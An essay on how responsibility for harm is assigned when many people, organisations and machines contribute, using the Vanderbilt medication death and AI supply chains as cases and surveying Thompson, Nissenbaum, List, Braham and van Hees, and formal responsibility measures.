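# When Responsibility for Harm Moves from Individuals to Systems

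## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. It arises when harm comes from a socio-technical system, meaning people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. Examples include a hospital, a mortgage market, and a language model with access to a company's files. A common response to such harm is to blame "the system", and a stronger version of this claim holds that individuals become less culpable as the system grows broader. The philosophers Dempsey and Sorell (2018) report that virtually no one holds a small group of institutions, let alone a few powerful people, responsible for the whole of the financial crisis. Similar claims are now made about AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes responsibility, control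 and knowledge as so fragmented that no participant has a complete view of the risks.

### One death at three widths

Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, died on 27 December 2017 after treatment at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. She was prescribed Versed, a sedative, but a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, injected her with vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, according to Michigan Public's (2022) report from Vaught's trial.

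The system boundary is the line around the people, bodies and devices that count as part of the system. If an investigator draws it as tightly as possible, it contains one nurse, Vaught, and one drug cabinet, and Vaught is the only candidate for blame. A pharmacist verified the order for Versed at 2:49 p.m., according to Patient Safety Solutions' *A Healthcare Workers Worst Fear* (2022), and at 2:59 Vaught used the cabinet's override function to take out vecuronium, which no one had ordered and no pharmacist had checked. The television station WBIR reported that she had failed to find Versed, typed "VE" and picked the first drug on the list. She then left without monitoring the patient.

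A wider boundary includes the hospital. In the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), federal inspectors recorded "immediate jeopardy" to patients and faulted the hospital for failing to ensure that all patients received care in a safe setting. The University of Florida (2022) told staff at its own hospitals that the hospital had also not reported the fatal error. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports a state investigator's testimony.

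A still wider boundary includes suppliers and regulators. Some observers thought the two-letter search contributed to the death. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Omnicell, which makes such cabinets, added a five-letter search in 2020 but left hospitals to opt in, while its competitor BD made five letters standard in 2022. Tennessee's health department first decided against disciplining Vaught, then reopened the matter, and the Board of Nursing revoked her licence in July 2021. All three descriptions cover the same injection, but the candidates for blame have grown from one nurse to include many managers, product designers and officials, most of whom never met the patient.

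### The argument in steps

The reasoning from wide systems to thin blame runs roughly as follows.

1. The wider the system, the more people and bodies contribute to the outcome.
2. The more contributors there are, the less each one controls the outcome and the less each one knows of the risk.
3. Culpability, in the sense of deserving blame, requires control and knowledge.
4. So the wider the system, the less culpable each contributor is.
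5. So responsibility for the harm rests with the system as a whole.

Step 1 is true almost by definition. Step 2 is an empirical generalisation that conflates the growth of an organisation with the widening of an inquiry. When an organisation grows, managers split up the tasks, and each worker may well control and know less. But widening an inquiry into a past event doesn't change how much control anyone had. Vaught could have read the label on the vial at 2:59 whether the investigation covers only her ward or also the factory that built the cabinet. A wider inquiry may still lower her culpability if it finds new facts, for example that overrides had become routine on her ward. Adding more people to the inquiry would not lower it by itself.

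The part of step 2 about knowledge needs similar care. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user of an AI system may be unaware of risks that others built into it: a supplier may keep its knowledge to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies. This part of step 2 holds for the user in all three cases, but in the first it does not hold for the supplier, who knew of the risk.

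Step 3 has the widest support. Oxford University Press' *The problem of many hands*, a summary for students of engineering ethics, traces it to Aristotle, who held that we are responsible for what we do voluntarily and with awareness. *Designing Responsibility*, by the political theorist Thompson (2017), adds that ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Step 4 therefore follows for only some contributors. An executive with a duty to find out about a hazard cannot use the company's size as an excuse for not knowing about it.

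Step 5 is the weakest. It seems to assume that every harm carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so any that individuals lose must pass to something else. The philosopher John Ladd rejected this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes him as saying that one person's being responsible does not entail that others are not. Step 5 also assumes that the system as a whole can be responsible. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that "collective responsibility" can mean either that each of a set of individuals bears some or that a collective agent bears it. A hospital has a board and a way of reaching decisions, and philosophers such as Philip Pettit argue that this is enough to make it an agent. The hospital, the cabinet makers and the state health department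 have no shared way of reaching decisions, so they cannot decide anything as a group. The argument therefore assigns responsibility to "the system" when the system is defined so broadly that it looks least like something one could blame.

### Three readings of "the system did it"

People who blame the system may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

On the explanatory reading, the system accounts for the harm better than any person does. The finance blog Macroresilience's *Fix The System, Don't Blame The Individuals* (2009) quotes John Sterman's textbook on system dynamics, which argues that different people in the same structure tend to behave alike, and that observers who explain behavior by character miss how the structure shaped it. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* makes a similar argument about a radiotherapy machine involved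 in a series of accidents. If someone has unplugged the camera in the treatment room, the operator cannot see a patient in trouble, so safety is a property of the whole arrangement, not of the machine alone. Comparisons can test this reading. If many nurses pick wrong drugs from a cabinet with a two-letter search, and the errors fall when the same nurses must type five letters, the cabinet explains the errors better than the nurses do.

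The moral reading is that individuals deserve less blame, which does not follow from the explanatory reading. *Being implicated* shows this with the example of a man pinned by a beam in his collapsed house. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, each hear his cries and walk on because the site is dirty and the weather is unpleasant. Any two of them could have moved the beam, but one alone could not. No single passer-by's indifference explains the death, since he would have died even if that person had stopped, yet each of them seems a fitting target of indignation. Testing the moral reading requires knowing what each contributor knew or should have known, and what each could have done. It also requires a standard of conduct. An error rate cannot supply one, because if nine in ten nurses would have made Vaught's mistake, that may excuse her or it may mean that nine in ten are careless.

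The practical reading is that nobody is in fact held to account. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), on AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly point to another part of the chain, while support desks pass the injured person back and forth. This reading can be checked against records of who had to explain, pay or accept a penalty. Vaught's case does not fit it well, because most of the blame in that wide system fell on one person. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of gross neglect of an impaired adult and negligent homicide, Patient Safety Solutions reported, while KFF Health News noted that Vanderbilt received no punishment for the error. Her lawyer called the affair a game of musical chairs in which the hospital had found a seat.

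### Four kinds of responsibility

Much of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which covers at least four relations between a person and a harm.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome, whether or not one was at fault. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) applies a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The override, the two-letter search, the misread drug and the missing monitoring plausibly belong to such a set for Murphey's death. A cause need not be the main one, so the nurse is still a cause if the cabinet's designer is one too. The paper treats causal responsibility as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability, but it is not sufficient for blame.

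Culpability also requires control over the act and either knowledge of the risk or a duty to know of it. Vaught's jury acquitted her of reckless homicide, the more serious charge, which differs from criminally negligent homicide largely in what the defendant knew. In American criminal law, recklessness broadly means disregarding a risk one is aware of, and criminal negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed.

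Liability is a legal duty to pay or to accept punishment, and it can exist without culpability. Vanderbilt settled with the family in January 2018 on condition that they not discuss the error in public, according to a timeline by UTCLE, a legal-education provider. Such settlements usually involve no finding of fault. Sharing liability among several wrongdoers does not necessarily reduce what each can be made to pay. Open Casebook's *Causation* explains that under joint and several liability, a court can hold each wrongdoer liable for up to 100% of the harm, and the injured party chooses whom to collect from, so long as the total does not exceed the loss.

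The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Vaught had to answer to the Board of Nursing and to a jury. The hospital told federal inspectors nothing, and began to answer to them only after an anonymous whistleblower alerted the authorities in October 2018, about nine months after the settlement. The maker of the cabinet was not a party to any of these proceedings.

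### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, the best-known account of why so often no one there answers for harm. About 25 years later, she, Cooper and colleagues restated the barriers for machine learning, in which developers fit a model to data instead of writing out its rules.

The barrier of many hands arises because companies build software in teams, use modules that other teams wrote, and run it on hardware from yet another source. Nissenbaum used the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of fault, which holds that a person is blameworthy only if they caused the harm and acted faultily in doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in computing, different people tend to meet these two conditions, with the programmer making the faulty choice and the user setting off the harm. Machine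 learning involves still more people. One group may frame the problem and select the data, another choose the type of model, others train and compare versions, and still others monitor the result after release. Many developers also start with a large company's pretrained model, which is itself the work of many people. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes suppliers who take responsibility only for the components they directly control. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address.

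The second barrier is the practice of blaming "bugs". Developers have long presented software errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is responsible. Machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because a statistical model will make some mistakes however carefully it is built. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say that they expected some misses. If its accuracy falls after release, they can blame a bug, although the cause may have been negligence or a failure to generalise to new patients.

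A related excuse is to make the computer a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing. In machine learning, the scapegoat can be an error rate. The developers of the cancer detector may present its 6% error rate as a fact about the system, even though people decided that 6% was good enough to release. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer can switch between the two excuses, calling an individual error a bug and, if that fails, saying that the model performed to specification. The term "responsibility gap" refers to a stronger claim than either excuse, that no human is responsible for some of what learning machines do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term to Andreas Matthias in 2004.

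The last barrier, ownership without liability, is the most deliberate. Software firms claim strong property rights over their products but disclaim liability for them in licences and terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers of machine-learning systems cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, and that manufacturers shift blame to users, as happened with accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

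All four barriers support the practical reading much more than the moral one, since hiding a culpable person, or shielding that person from liability, does not make him or her any less culpable. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think that even the word "barrier" is too hopeful. They argue that some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions leave nobody who can be held accountable, and they list 20 conditions under which this happens, such as AI agents spawning further agents faster than anyone can trace. The list is useful, but it does not show how common the problem is. They found their literature by searching for variants of the word "unaccountable", which favours work by writers who already believe in the phenomenon, and they acknowledge that their counts of passages do not measure prevalence. They also allow that accountability may become possible again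 if the arrangement changes, which brings their position closer to Nissenbaum's than the title suggests.

### What each kind of evidence can test

We can use philosophical argument to test whether step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, and whether a whole can be responsible when its members are not, but not to find out how much the people in an actual hospital or AI company control or know. With a formal model, we can calculate each contributor's share of an outcome once someone has specified who could affect what, but the result depends on that specification, and therefore on where the modeller drew the boundary.

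Inquiry reports are the best source on how a failure unfolded, but a poor guide to whether anyone was culpable, because investigators often decline to say. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 said its aim was not to assign individual blame, and Thompson cites a co-chair's later explanation that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Experiments, unlike inquiries, can vary the number of contributors while holding the conduct constant. But they measure how people behave or whom they blame, and people may blame the wrong person.

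Court records bear directly on the practical reading, but they give a distorted picture. Prosecutions for medical error tend to depend more on how severe the outcome was than on how culpable the act was, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, and confidential settlements like Vanderbilt's keep some cases out of court. Incident reports and interviews cover AI systems that no court has yet dealt with, but they include only what somebody noticed and chose to tell. When Nguyen and colleagues applied their 20 conditions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, they marked the three they did not find as "not detected" rather than absent, because they had only three public sources.

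## Philosophical arguments about responsibility in groups and systems

When many people contribute to a harm, each can usually point to the others. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He thought that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or blaming the whole body collectively, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted voluntarily, and then to examine the excuses officials offer on each count. These excuses bear on step 4 of the argument from wide systems to thin blame, which says that contributors become less culpable as the system widens. If an excuse fails in a large organisation for the same reasons as in a small one, the organisation's size does not make the person who offers it less culpable.

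### The excuses

In his 2017 paper, Thompson concedes that the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is more likely to be true in large organisations, because one employee can easily replace another. Suppose a clerk signs a false safety certificate, knowing that a colleague would otherwise have signed it. If the colleague had signed instead, she could have pointed to a third clerk, and so on around the office. If the excuse clears one of them, it clears them all, and nobody is responsible for the certificate even though somebody freely signed it.

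That argument won't persuade anyone who already believes that some wrongful harms are nobody's fault, since it only shows that the excuse leads to that conclusion. Thompson's stronger reply concerns causation. On the simplest test, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so an act is not a cause if another would have produced the same outcome in its place. Thompson follows the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, who count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. If two people each put a lethal dose into the same cup, this test counts both acts as causes, while the simple test counts neither. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused all the environmental damage of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but some people did cause the failure to take the usual precautions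 when drilling the well.

Another excuse is "I was only a small part of it." Thompson answers with Joel Feinberg's distinction between being a cause and being singled out as *the* cause. An oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the crew on the rig, yet deserve to be singled out because his failures breached a duty. Causation is a threshold here, in that a person either contributed or did not. The degree of responsibility depends on how far the person could have acted otherwise, and the number of other contributors matters only if it changes what that person could do or know. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that causal responsibility is so diluted across teams that build autonomous systems that assigning it to any subset may be hard to justify. On Thompson's test, however, a programmer whose code was necessary to the failure is just as much a cause whatever the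 team's size, and the difficulty is tracing who contributed.

Executives also plead ignorance of what a distant drilling crew was doing. Thompson replies that they are responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they did not foresee the particular act. Such mistakes are probable when a company strongly rewards finishing fast. An organisation's size weakens the executive's excuse, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them.

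When officials say "I had no choice," they usually mean that they did not choose the options. In Aristotle's example, a sea captain must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Thompson holds the captain responsible only for choosing between those two. He allows that American regulators may have had to accept the greater risks of drilling in deep water, but they had the authority to make the companies spend correspondingly more on safety.

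### Is blame a fixed sum?

Thompson nevertheless writes that even after everyone has received the blame they are due, the enormity of the disaster exceeds the sum of what they did. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Christian List describes a similar shortfall, in which the responsibility of individuals adds up to less than the amount that seems to fit the harm. Both treat responsibility as a quantity that ought to match the damage.

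Several people can each be fully guilty of the same harm. If two people plan a murder and carry it out together, recruiting a third person would not split the guilt three ways. However many accomplices there are, each intended the death, knew what the others were doing and could have withdrawn. Compensation, by contrast, behaves like a fixed sum, capped at the loss, which may be why people talk of "shares" of blame. A formal measure can quantify each person's influence over an outcome, but that influence alone does not determine the person's guilt.

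People can be fully guilty of a harm even if each contributes only a tiny part of it, provided they know what they are joining. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are about to eat, each with a bowl of 100 beans. In one version, each bandit takes one villager's whole bowl. In another, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers end up just as hungry and the bandits just as well fed, so the bandits are no less guilty.

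The result is different when contributors do not know what they are part of, have no duty to find out, and could not have helped by acting otherwise. Suppose 1,000 savers have a pension fund that, through a chain of intermediaries, owns part of a company that secretly poisons a river. Each saver deserves little or no blame because each is ignorant and powerless, not because the guilt is divided by 1,000. A single saver who was equally ignorant and powerless would deserve no more blame. A large number of contributors is at most a sign that many of them may be ignorant or powerless. If one of the savers knew about the poison and could have stopped it, that person would be no less culpable because there were 999 others.

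The supposed shortfall also looks less troubling when blame depends on fault rather than damage. A flood can kill thousands without anyone being at fault, and a brief lapse of attention can wreck a factory, so there is no general reason to expect the total blame individuals deserve to match the size of a disaster. List himself warns against inferring that groups must be responsible merely because gaps in responsibility are undesirable. He writes that such gaps may simply be an unfortunate fact about morality. His case for group responsibility therefore has to rest on what groups are like.

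### A launch that most of the board opposes

List developed that case with Philip Pettit, partly from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three board members must decide whether to launch a rocket. Under their rules, they vote separately on whether a part is sound and whether the weather is safe, and they launch if a majority votes yes on each question.

| Member | Is the part sound? | Is the weather safe? | Member's own view on launching |
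|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Launch |
| B | Yes | No | Do not launch |
| C | No | Yes | Do not launch |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Do not launch |

The board launches even though two of its three members think it should not, and nobody has miscounted or lied. If the board also took a majority vote on the launch itself, it would hold that the part is sound, that the weather is safe, that these two facts are enough to justify a launch, and that it should not launch. List points to the general result that a democratic group following the majority on each of several logically linked questions cannot guarantee consistent views. To stay consistent, it must sometimes depart from what most of its members think, so the board's judgement is not simply the majority's.

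With only two questions, at least one member must favour the launch, because two majorities require four yes votes, and among three people somebody must have said yes to both. A third question removes that guarantee. Suppose the board also asks whether the crew is ready, and A says no while B and C say yes. Every question now has a majority of two, but every member has one reason to refuse, so the board launches even though all three members oppose it. In List's own example, each of three judges finds a different element of a breach of contract missing, but majorities find each of the three elements present, so the court holds the defendant liable. If blame required having supported the final decision, nobody on such a court or board could be blamed for it.

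### Groups as agents

The vote shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but this isn't enough to make the group deserve blame. List applies the same three conditions to groups as to people. A group must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgement, must have reasonable access to the relevant information, and must control its choice. He starts from the less demanding idea of an intentional agent, which is anything, even a thermostat, that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. Economists routinely explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit in light of their beliefs. List argues that if such explanations are indispensable, they give us a provisional reason to believe that firms really are agents.

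The capacity for moral judgement is more demanding, and whether a company has it depends on how it is organised. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are "conversable" agents, which roughly means that others can address them and expect an answer. He also argues that any such agent is fit to be held responsible.

One objection to holding a company responsible is that it does nothing unless its people do something, so its responsibility must reduce to theirs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* connects this dispute to the deeper question of whether facts about individuals can in principle explain everything that groups do. List replies that a person also does nothing without working muscles and a cerebellum, yet the person is still the one who acts. The comparison is imperfect because an employee, unlike a cerebellum,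 can refuse an order. List anticipates this point, arguing that even if a small agent performed the cerebellum's work, the person's actions would still be the person's own. That is a fair defence of the company's agency, but it does not excuse the employee. List agrees that people may be responsible for knowingly carrying out a group's decision, authorising it, or designing the organisation that made it.

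Thompson doubts that it matters much whether companies are moral agents, since courts can fine a company whether or not it is one, and individual members bear the consequences either way. He is right about fines, but List's conditions could also be used in licensing. List proposes that powerful groups should have to show that they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible before they receive permission to operate. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after leaving Zeebrugge, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the operating company, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List concludes that if the company lacked such procedures, it should never have run ferries.

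### Responsibility voids and how rules can avoid them

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers have been too quick to claim that individual responsibility falls short. In their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they are an autonomous agent, helped cause it, and had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to contribute to it. A responsibility void exists when people's combined actions produce an outcome for which none of them meets these conditions.

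Under their test, even B, who opposed the launch, is partly responsible for it. A and B cast the two yes votes on the part, and A and C cast the two on the weather, so all three helped to cause the launch. Each could also have stopped it alone by changing one yes vote, which would have broken a majority. B, for example, could have voted that the part was unsound.

But B believed that the part was sound. Pettit's void depends on treating a dishonest vote as unacceptable, and Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this kind of void "normative" because a moral rule about voting creates it. They regard strategic voting as reasonable. That is plausible in politics but less so on a safety board, where a false finding about a part could mislead engineers who rely on it later. B has better options if the rules allow them, such as calling for a vote on the launch itself or refusing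 to sign. B shares the blame if B could have done either and stayed silent, but if the rules ruled out both, the people who wrote or kept them are more to blame than B.

Some decision rules prevent responsibility voids by giving every member a way to resist. Under the board's rule, a yes vote can only make a launch more likely. A member who wants to prevent a launch therefore does best to vote no on everything, and if all three members had done that, there would have been no launch. So if the board launches, at least one member did less than they could have to prevent it. This reasoning assumes that members may vote strategically and that they don't reasonably but mistakenly believe their votes cannot matter. Braham and van Hees call voids that arise from such mistaken beliefs "epistemic" and consider them rare in committees.

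Braham and van Hees prove, however, that only a procedure with a dictator, meaning someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do, can both avoid voids and make all the responsible people responsible for exactly the same features of the outcome. Every other procedure allows either voids or what they call fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features. They imagine a hiring committee whose votes tie between Ben, Alice and Charlie until the chair's vote decides it for Ben. Ben and Alice are both social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man, and only the chair is responsible for both.

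People can easily mistake fragmentation for a void, because someone who asks "Who is responsible for this appointment?" may get three partial answers and conclude that nobody is. Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly helps, because each narrower question has an answer. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids and dictators, though they admit that it lets contributors argue about whose feature of the outcome matters more.

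They are less confident outside committees. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or Café Central, and each goes to a different one. If both places were equally likely, neither friend could have reduced the chance of a failed meeting by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for it. The same kind of coordination failure can cause serious harm. The economist Samuel Bowles described farmers in the Indian village of Palanpur who sowed their crops too late. All would have harvested more if everyone had sown early, but a farmer who did so alone would have lost the seed to birds, and nobody had the job of setting a common date.

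### Companies and markets

Unlike a company, Palanpur's farmers had no procedure for deciding together. When people complain to a company, it can investigate, vote on the matter and change its rules, and a court can penalise it if it does not. A market has no such procedure either. Its prices come from many separate purchases and sales. Each buyer and seller makes decisions, but the market as a whole does not, so a complaint addressed to "the housing market" has no recipient.

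List's example of a group at the far end of this range is a crowd in a town centre. Pedestrians converge in a way no one could have foreseen, causing a stampede that hurts people, although neither the pedestrians nor the police nor the local government did anything wrong. List sees no responsibility to assign and considers the crowd too amorphous to bear any. A market also has no common procedure, but its participants often know more about what they are doing. Some traders, for example, may fully understand that they are selling worthless goods.

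Saying "the company did it" can be a moral judgement, but saying "the market did it" can only explain what happened. List quotes a 1970 article in which the philosopher Virginia Held argued that an organised group's moral responsibility for a failure does not imply that any particular member is responsible. But if a random collection of people is responsible, she argued, each of them seems to be responsible too. On her reasoning, a banker who blames "the market" is blaming either every participant, including himself, or nobody.

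The contrast is one of degree. Many markets contain organised parts, such as an exchange with a rulebook or a regulator with the power to suspend trading, and these can be held responsible for what they do. Held also thought that strangers could be responsible for failing to organise themselves when the need was obvious, as when passengers on a train could together stop one man from strangling another. Her example works because the passengers can see the attack and one another. Participants in a global market usually cannot see one another or the harm they produce together, and it may take years before anyone understands that harm.

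### Shared responsibility and accountability sinks

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young called harms of this kind structural injustices, in which many people act within accepted rules, mostly for decent reasons, and together leave others exposed to poverty or domination. The global clothing trade was one of her main examples. A shopper who buys a shirt made in a sweatshop takes part in the process that keeps such factories running. On Young's "social connection model", this creates a responsibility to join others in changing that process, but carries no blame for the past. Young kept ordinary blame for people like a foreman who locks the fire exit, who wrongs the workers in a way the shopper does not. People share the responsibility to change the process to different degrees, depending on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to act together.

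Martha Nussbaum raised the main difficulty in her foreword to Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). If people ought to work for change and do nothing year after year, they eventually fail in a duty, and it seems odd to say that this failure can never be blameworthy. Her objection seems right, because a responsibility that people can neglect indefinitely without blame requires very little of them. But if neglect can become blameworthy, Young's model exempts people from blame only temporarily, and the exemption ends sooner for those with the most power and knowledge.

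Young would ask something of almost everyone connected to a harm, but Goetze makes a narrower proposal for computing. He accepts that no human may be blameworthy for some harms that autonomous systems cause, yet holds that the professionals who design these systems must take responsibility for those harms because of a special connection between their agency and the systems. His approach has the practical advantage of making clear who should act, though it may let a profession accept responsibility in cases where some of its members deserve blame.

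Dan Davies, a former investment bank analyst, suggests that organisations sometimes create the diffusion of responsibility rather than merely suffer from it. His book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that break the link between the people who make a decision and the people affected by it. A rulebook, a set of best practices or a computer system can be an accountability sink. For example, a passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight argues with a gate agent who has no power to give it back, and whoever wrote the overbooking policy never hears the complaint. Davies, who draws on the management theorist Stafford Beer, is as interested in the lost feedback as in the lost blame, because an organisation cannot correct mistakes it does not hear about.

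Davies's sinks and Young's structures can look the same to the passenger, but it matters whether anyone arranged the diffusion of responsibility. If nobody did, Young's call for joint reform may be all that is available. If an organisation did, someone chose the policy, someone benefits from it, and someone could give the gate agent the power to make exceptions. An accountability sink is therefore not a responsibility void, and it may well protect a culpable person. Organisations also have good reasons to adopt fixed rules, including speed and equal treatment, so not every sink is designed to deflect blame. It is better evidence of fault when managers have learned that a rule is doing harm and still leave people with no way to challenge it.

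### Does blaming the system excuse its designers?

Critics worry that systemic explanations protect the most powerful people, because those who designed a bad organisation can blame it just as everyone else in it can. The report of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 gives this worry some support. It cited a "failure of imagination" and, as Thompson complains, used phrases such as "Information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. He argues that avoiding names also weakened the reforms, because without knowing who decided what, nobody can tell how much of a failure came from the structure and how much from the people in it.

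The best reply is that people design systems, so the ordinary conditions for blame apply to designing them. Those who set up an organisation may not foresee how it will fail. But Thompson holds that once its harmful effects become visible, people who have the knowledge and power to change it and fail to do so may be responsible for the harm that follows, even large-scale harm. A structural explanation therefore widens the group of people who may be responsible to include those who left the structure as it was.

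This reply does not cover every case. An organisation's structure often results from many decisions made over decades, some by people who have since left. People who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and those who could have fixed it may not have known, though Thompson thinks they usually should have. For past harms, a search for the designers can therefore run into the problem of many hands again. Thompson proposes giving named people the continuing job of monitoring the structure and changing it or recommending changes. If they neglect that job, others will know whom to blame, even when many hands caused the disaster itself. He admits that it is ironic to solve the problem by involving more people, but these people have precisely defined duties.

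Such overseers need independence and knowledge, and the two can conflict, because the best-informed people often have friends inside the organisation. Before the Gulf spill, one American agency both promoted offshore drilling and policed its safety. The government later split the agency into three. This separated the tasks, but the people who knew the industry best still tended to come from it. Thompson would therefore add a council of citizens willing to challenge the experts. Alaska gained one after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but a bill to require such councils in other regions failed in Congress.

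## Formal measures of each contributor's share

Computer scientists have tried to measure contributions to a harm more finely than Thompson's threshold does, and their formulas let us calculate whether each person's responsibility falls as others join in. The result depends on the formula and on how the contributions combine to produce the harm.

### How close each contributor came to being decisive

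Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) uses an election as an example. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of his supporters could have changed the result by switching. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the result. Chockler and Halpern therefore count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive had some of the other votes been different, and they grade the voter's responsibility by how many of the others would have had to change.

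A contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that contributor. At 6–5, k is 0, so each majority voter has degree 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before this voter's switch could defeat Mr B, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. Anyone who is not a cause, such as a voter for the losing side, has degree 0.

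These degrees are not shares of a total, since they add up to 6 among the majority in a 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in an 11–0 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the same definition, warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it always lies between 0 and 1.

Voters' degrees of responsibility can differ between two votes with the same turnout. At 1001–0 each voter's degree is 1/501, but at 501–500 each majority voter has degree 1. In simple cases like these, k + 1 is the size of the smallest group, including this contributor, that could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. In the earlier example of the man pinned by a beam that any two of three passers-by could have moved, each passer-by needed one other to stop, so k is 1 and each has degree 1/2. If ten people had walked past, each would still have degree 1/2. If the beam had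 been heavier and taken five of those ten to lift, each would have degree 1/5.

### Three contributors and ten

Suppose three inspectors each check the same part, and all three miss the crack that causes an accident. Any of them could have prevented the accident alone, so each has degree 1. If ten inspectors all miss it, each still has degree 1. Now suppose three workers each leave a valve open, and one open valve is enough to flood the basement. Closing one worker's valve would prevent the flood only if the other two were already closed, so k is 2 and each worker has degree 1/3. With ten workers and ten open valves, each has degree 1/10.

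The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a fixed total. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the unique fair division rule in cooperative games. To calculate it, one imagines the contributors failing one at a time, assigns the whole harm to the one whose failure causes it, and averages over every possible order. Three inspectors can fail in six orders. The last to fail causes the accident, and each inspector is last in two of the six orders, so each one's share is 1/3. Among the workers, the first open valve causes the flood, and each worker is first in two of the six orders, so each share is again 1/3. With ten people, each share is 1/10 in both cases.

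| How the harm arises | Contributors | Degree of responsibility (each) | Shapley value (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if every contributor fails | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Only if every contributor fails | 10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Any one failure is enough, and all fail | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Any one failure is enough, and all fail | 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The inspectors' Shapley values fall because the shares must sum to one. Ten people in identical positions each get a tenth, whatever they did. The inspectors' degree of responsibility stays at 1 because that measure has no requirement to sum to one. Citing Shapley values as evidence that each person's responsibility shrinks in large systems therefore assumes the conclusion.

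The rule makes sense when people have to divide something, such as a repair bill. It also matches a common feeling about voting. Chockler and Halpern compare the only voter in a 1–0 election with one of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election. Both have a degree of responsibility of 1, but the second may well protest that 99 others voted the same way. The Shapley value gives the first voter 1 and the second 1/100.

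Because the total is fixed, however, the shares depend on how an investigator counts the contributors. Suppose that three firms each had to fail for an accident to happen, so each has a share of 1/3. If one of them had split its task between two subsidiaries, both of which had to fail, there would be four contributors with 1/4 each. The other two firms' shares would drop from 1/3 to 1/4, although neither did anything differently. Drawing a wider system boundary can lower the shares in the same way.

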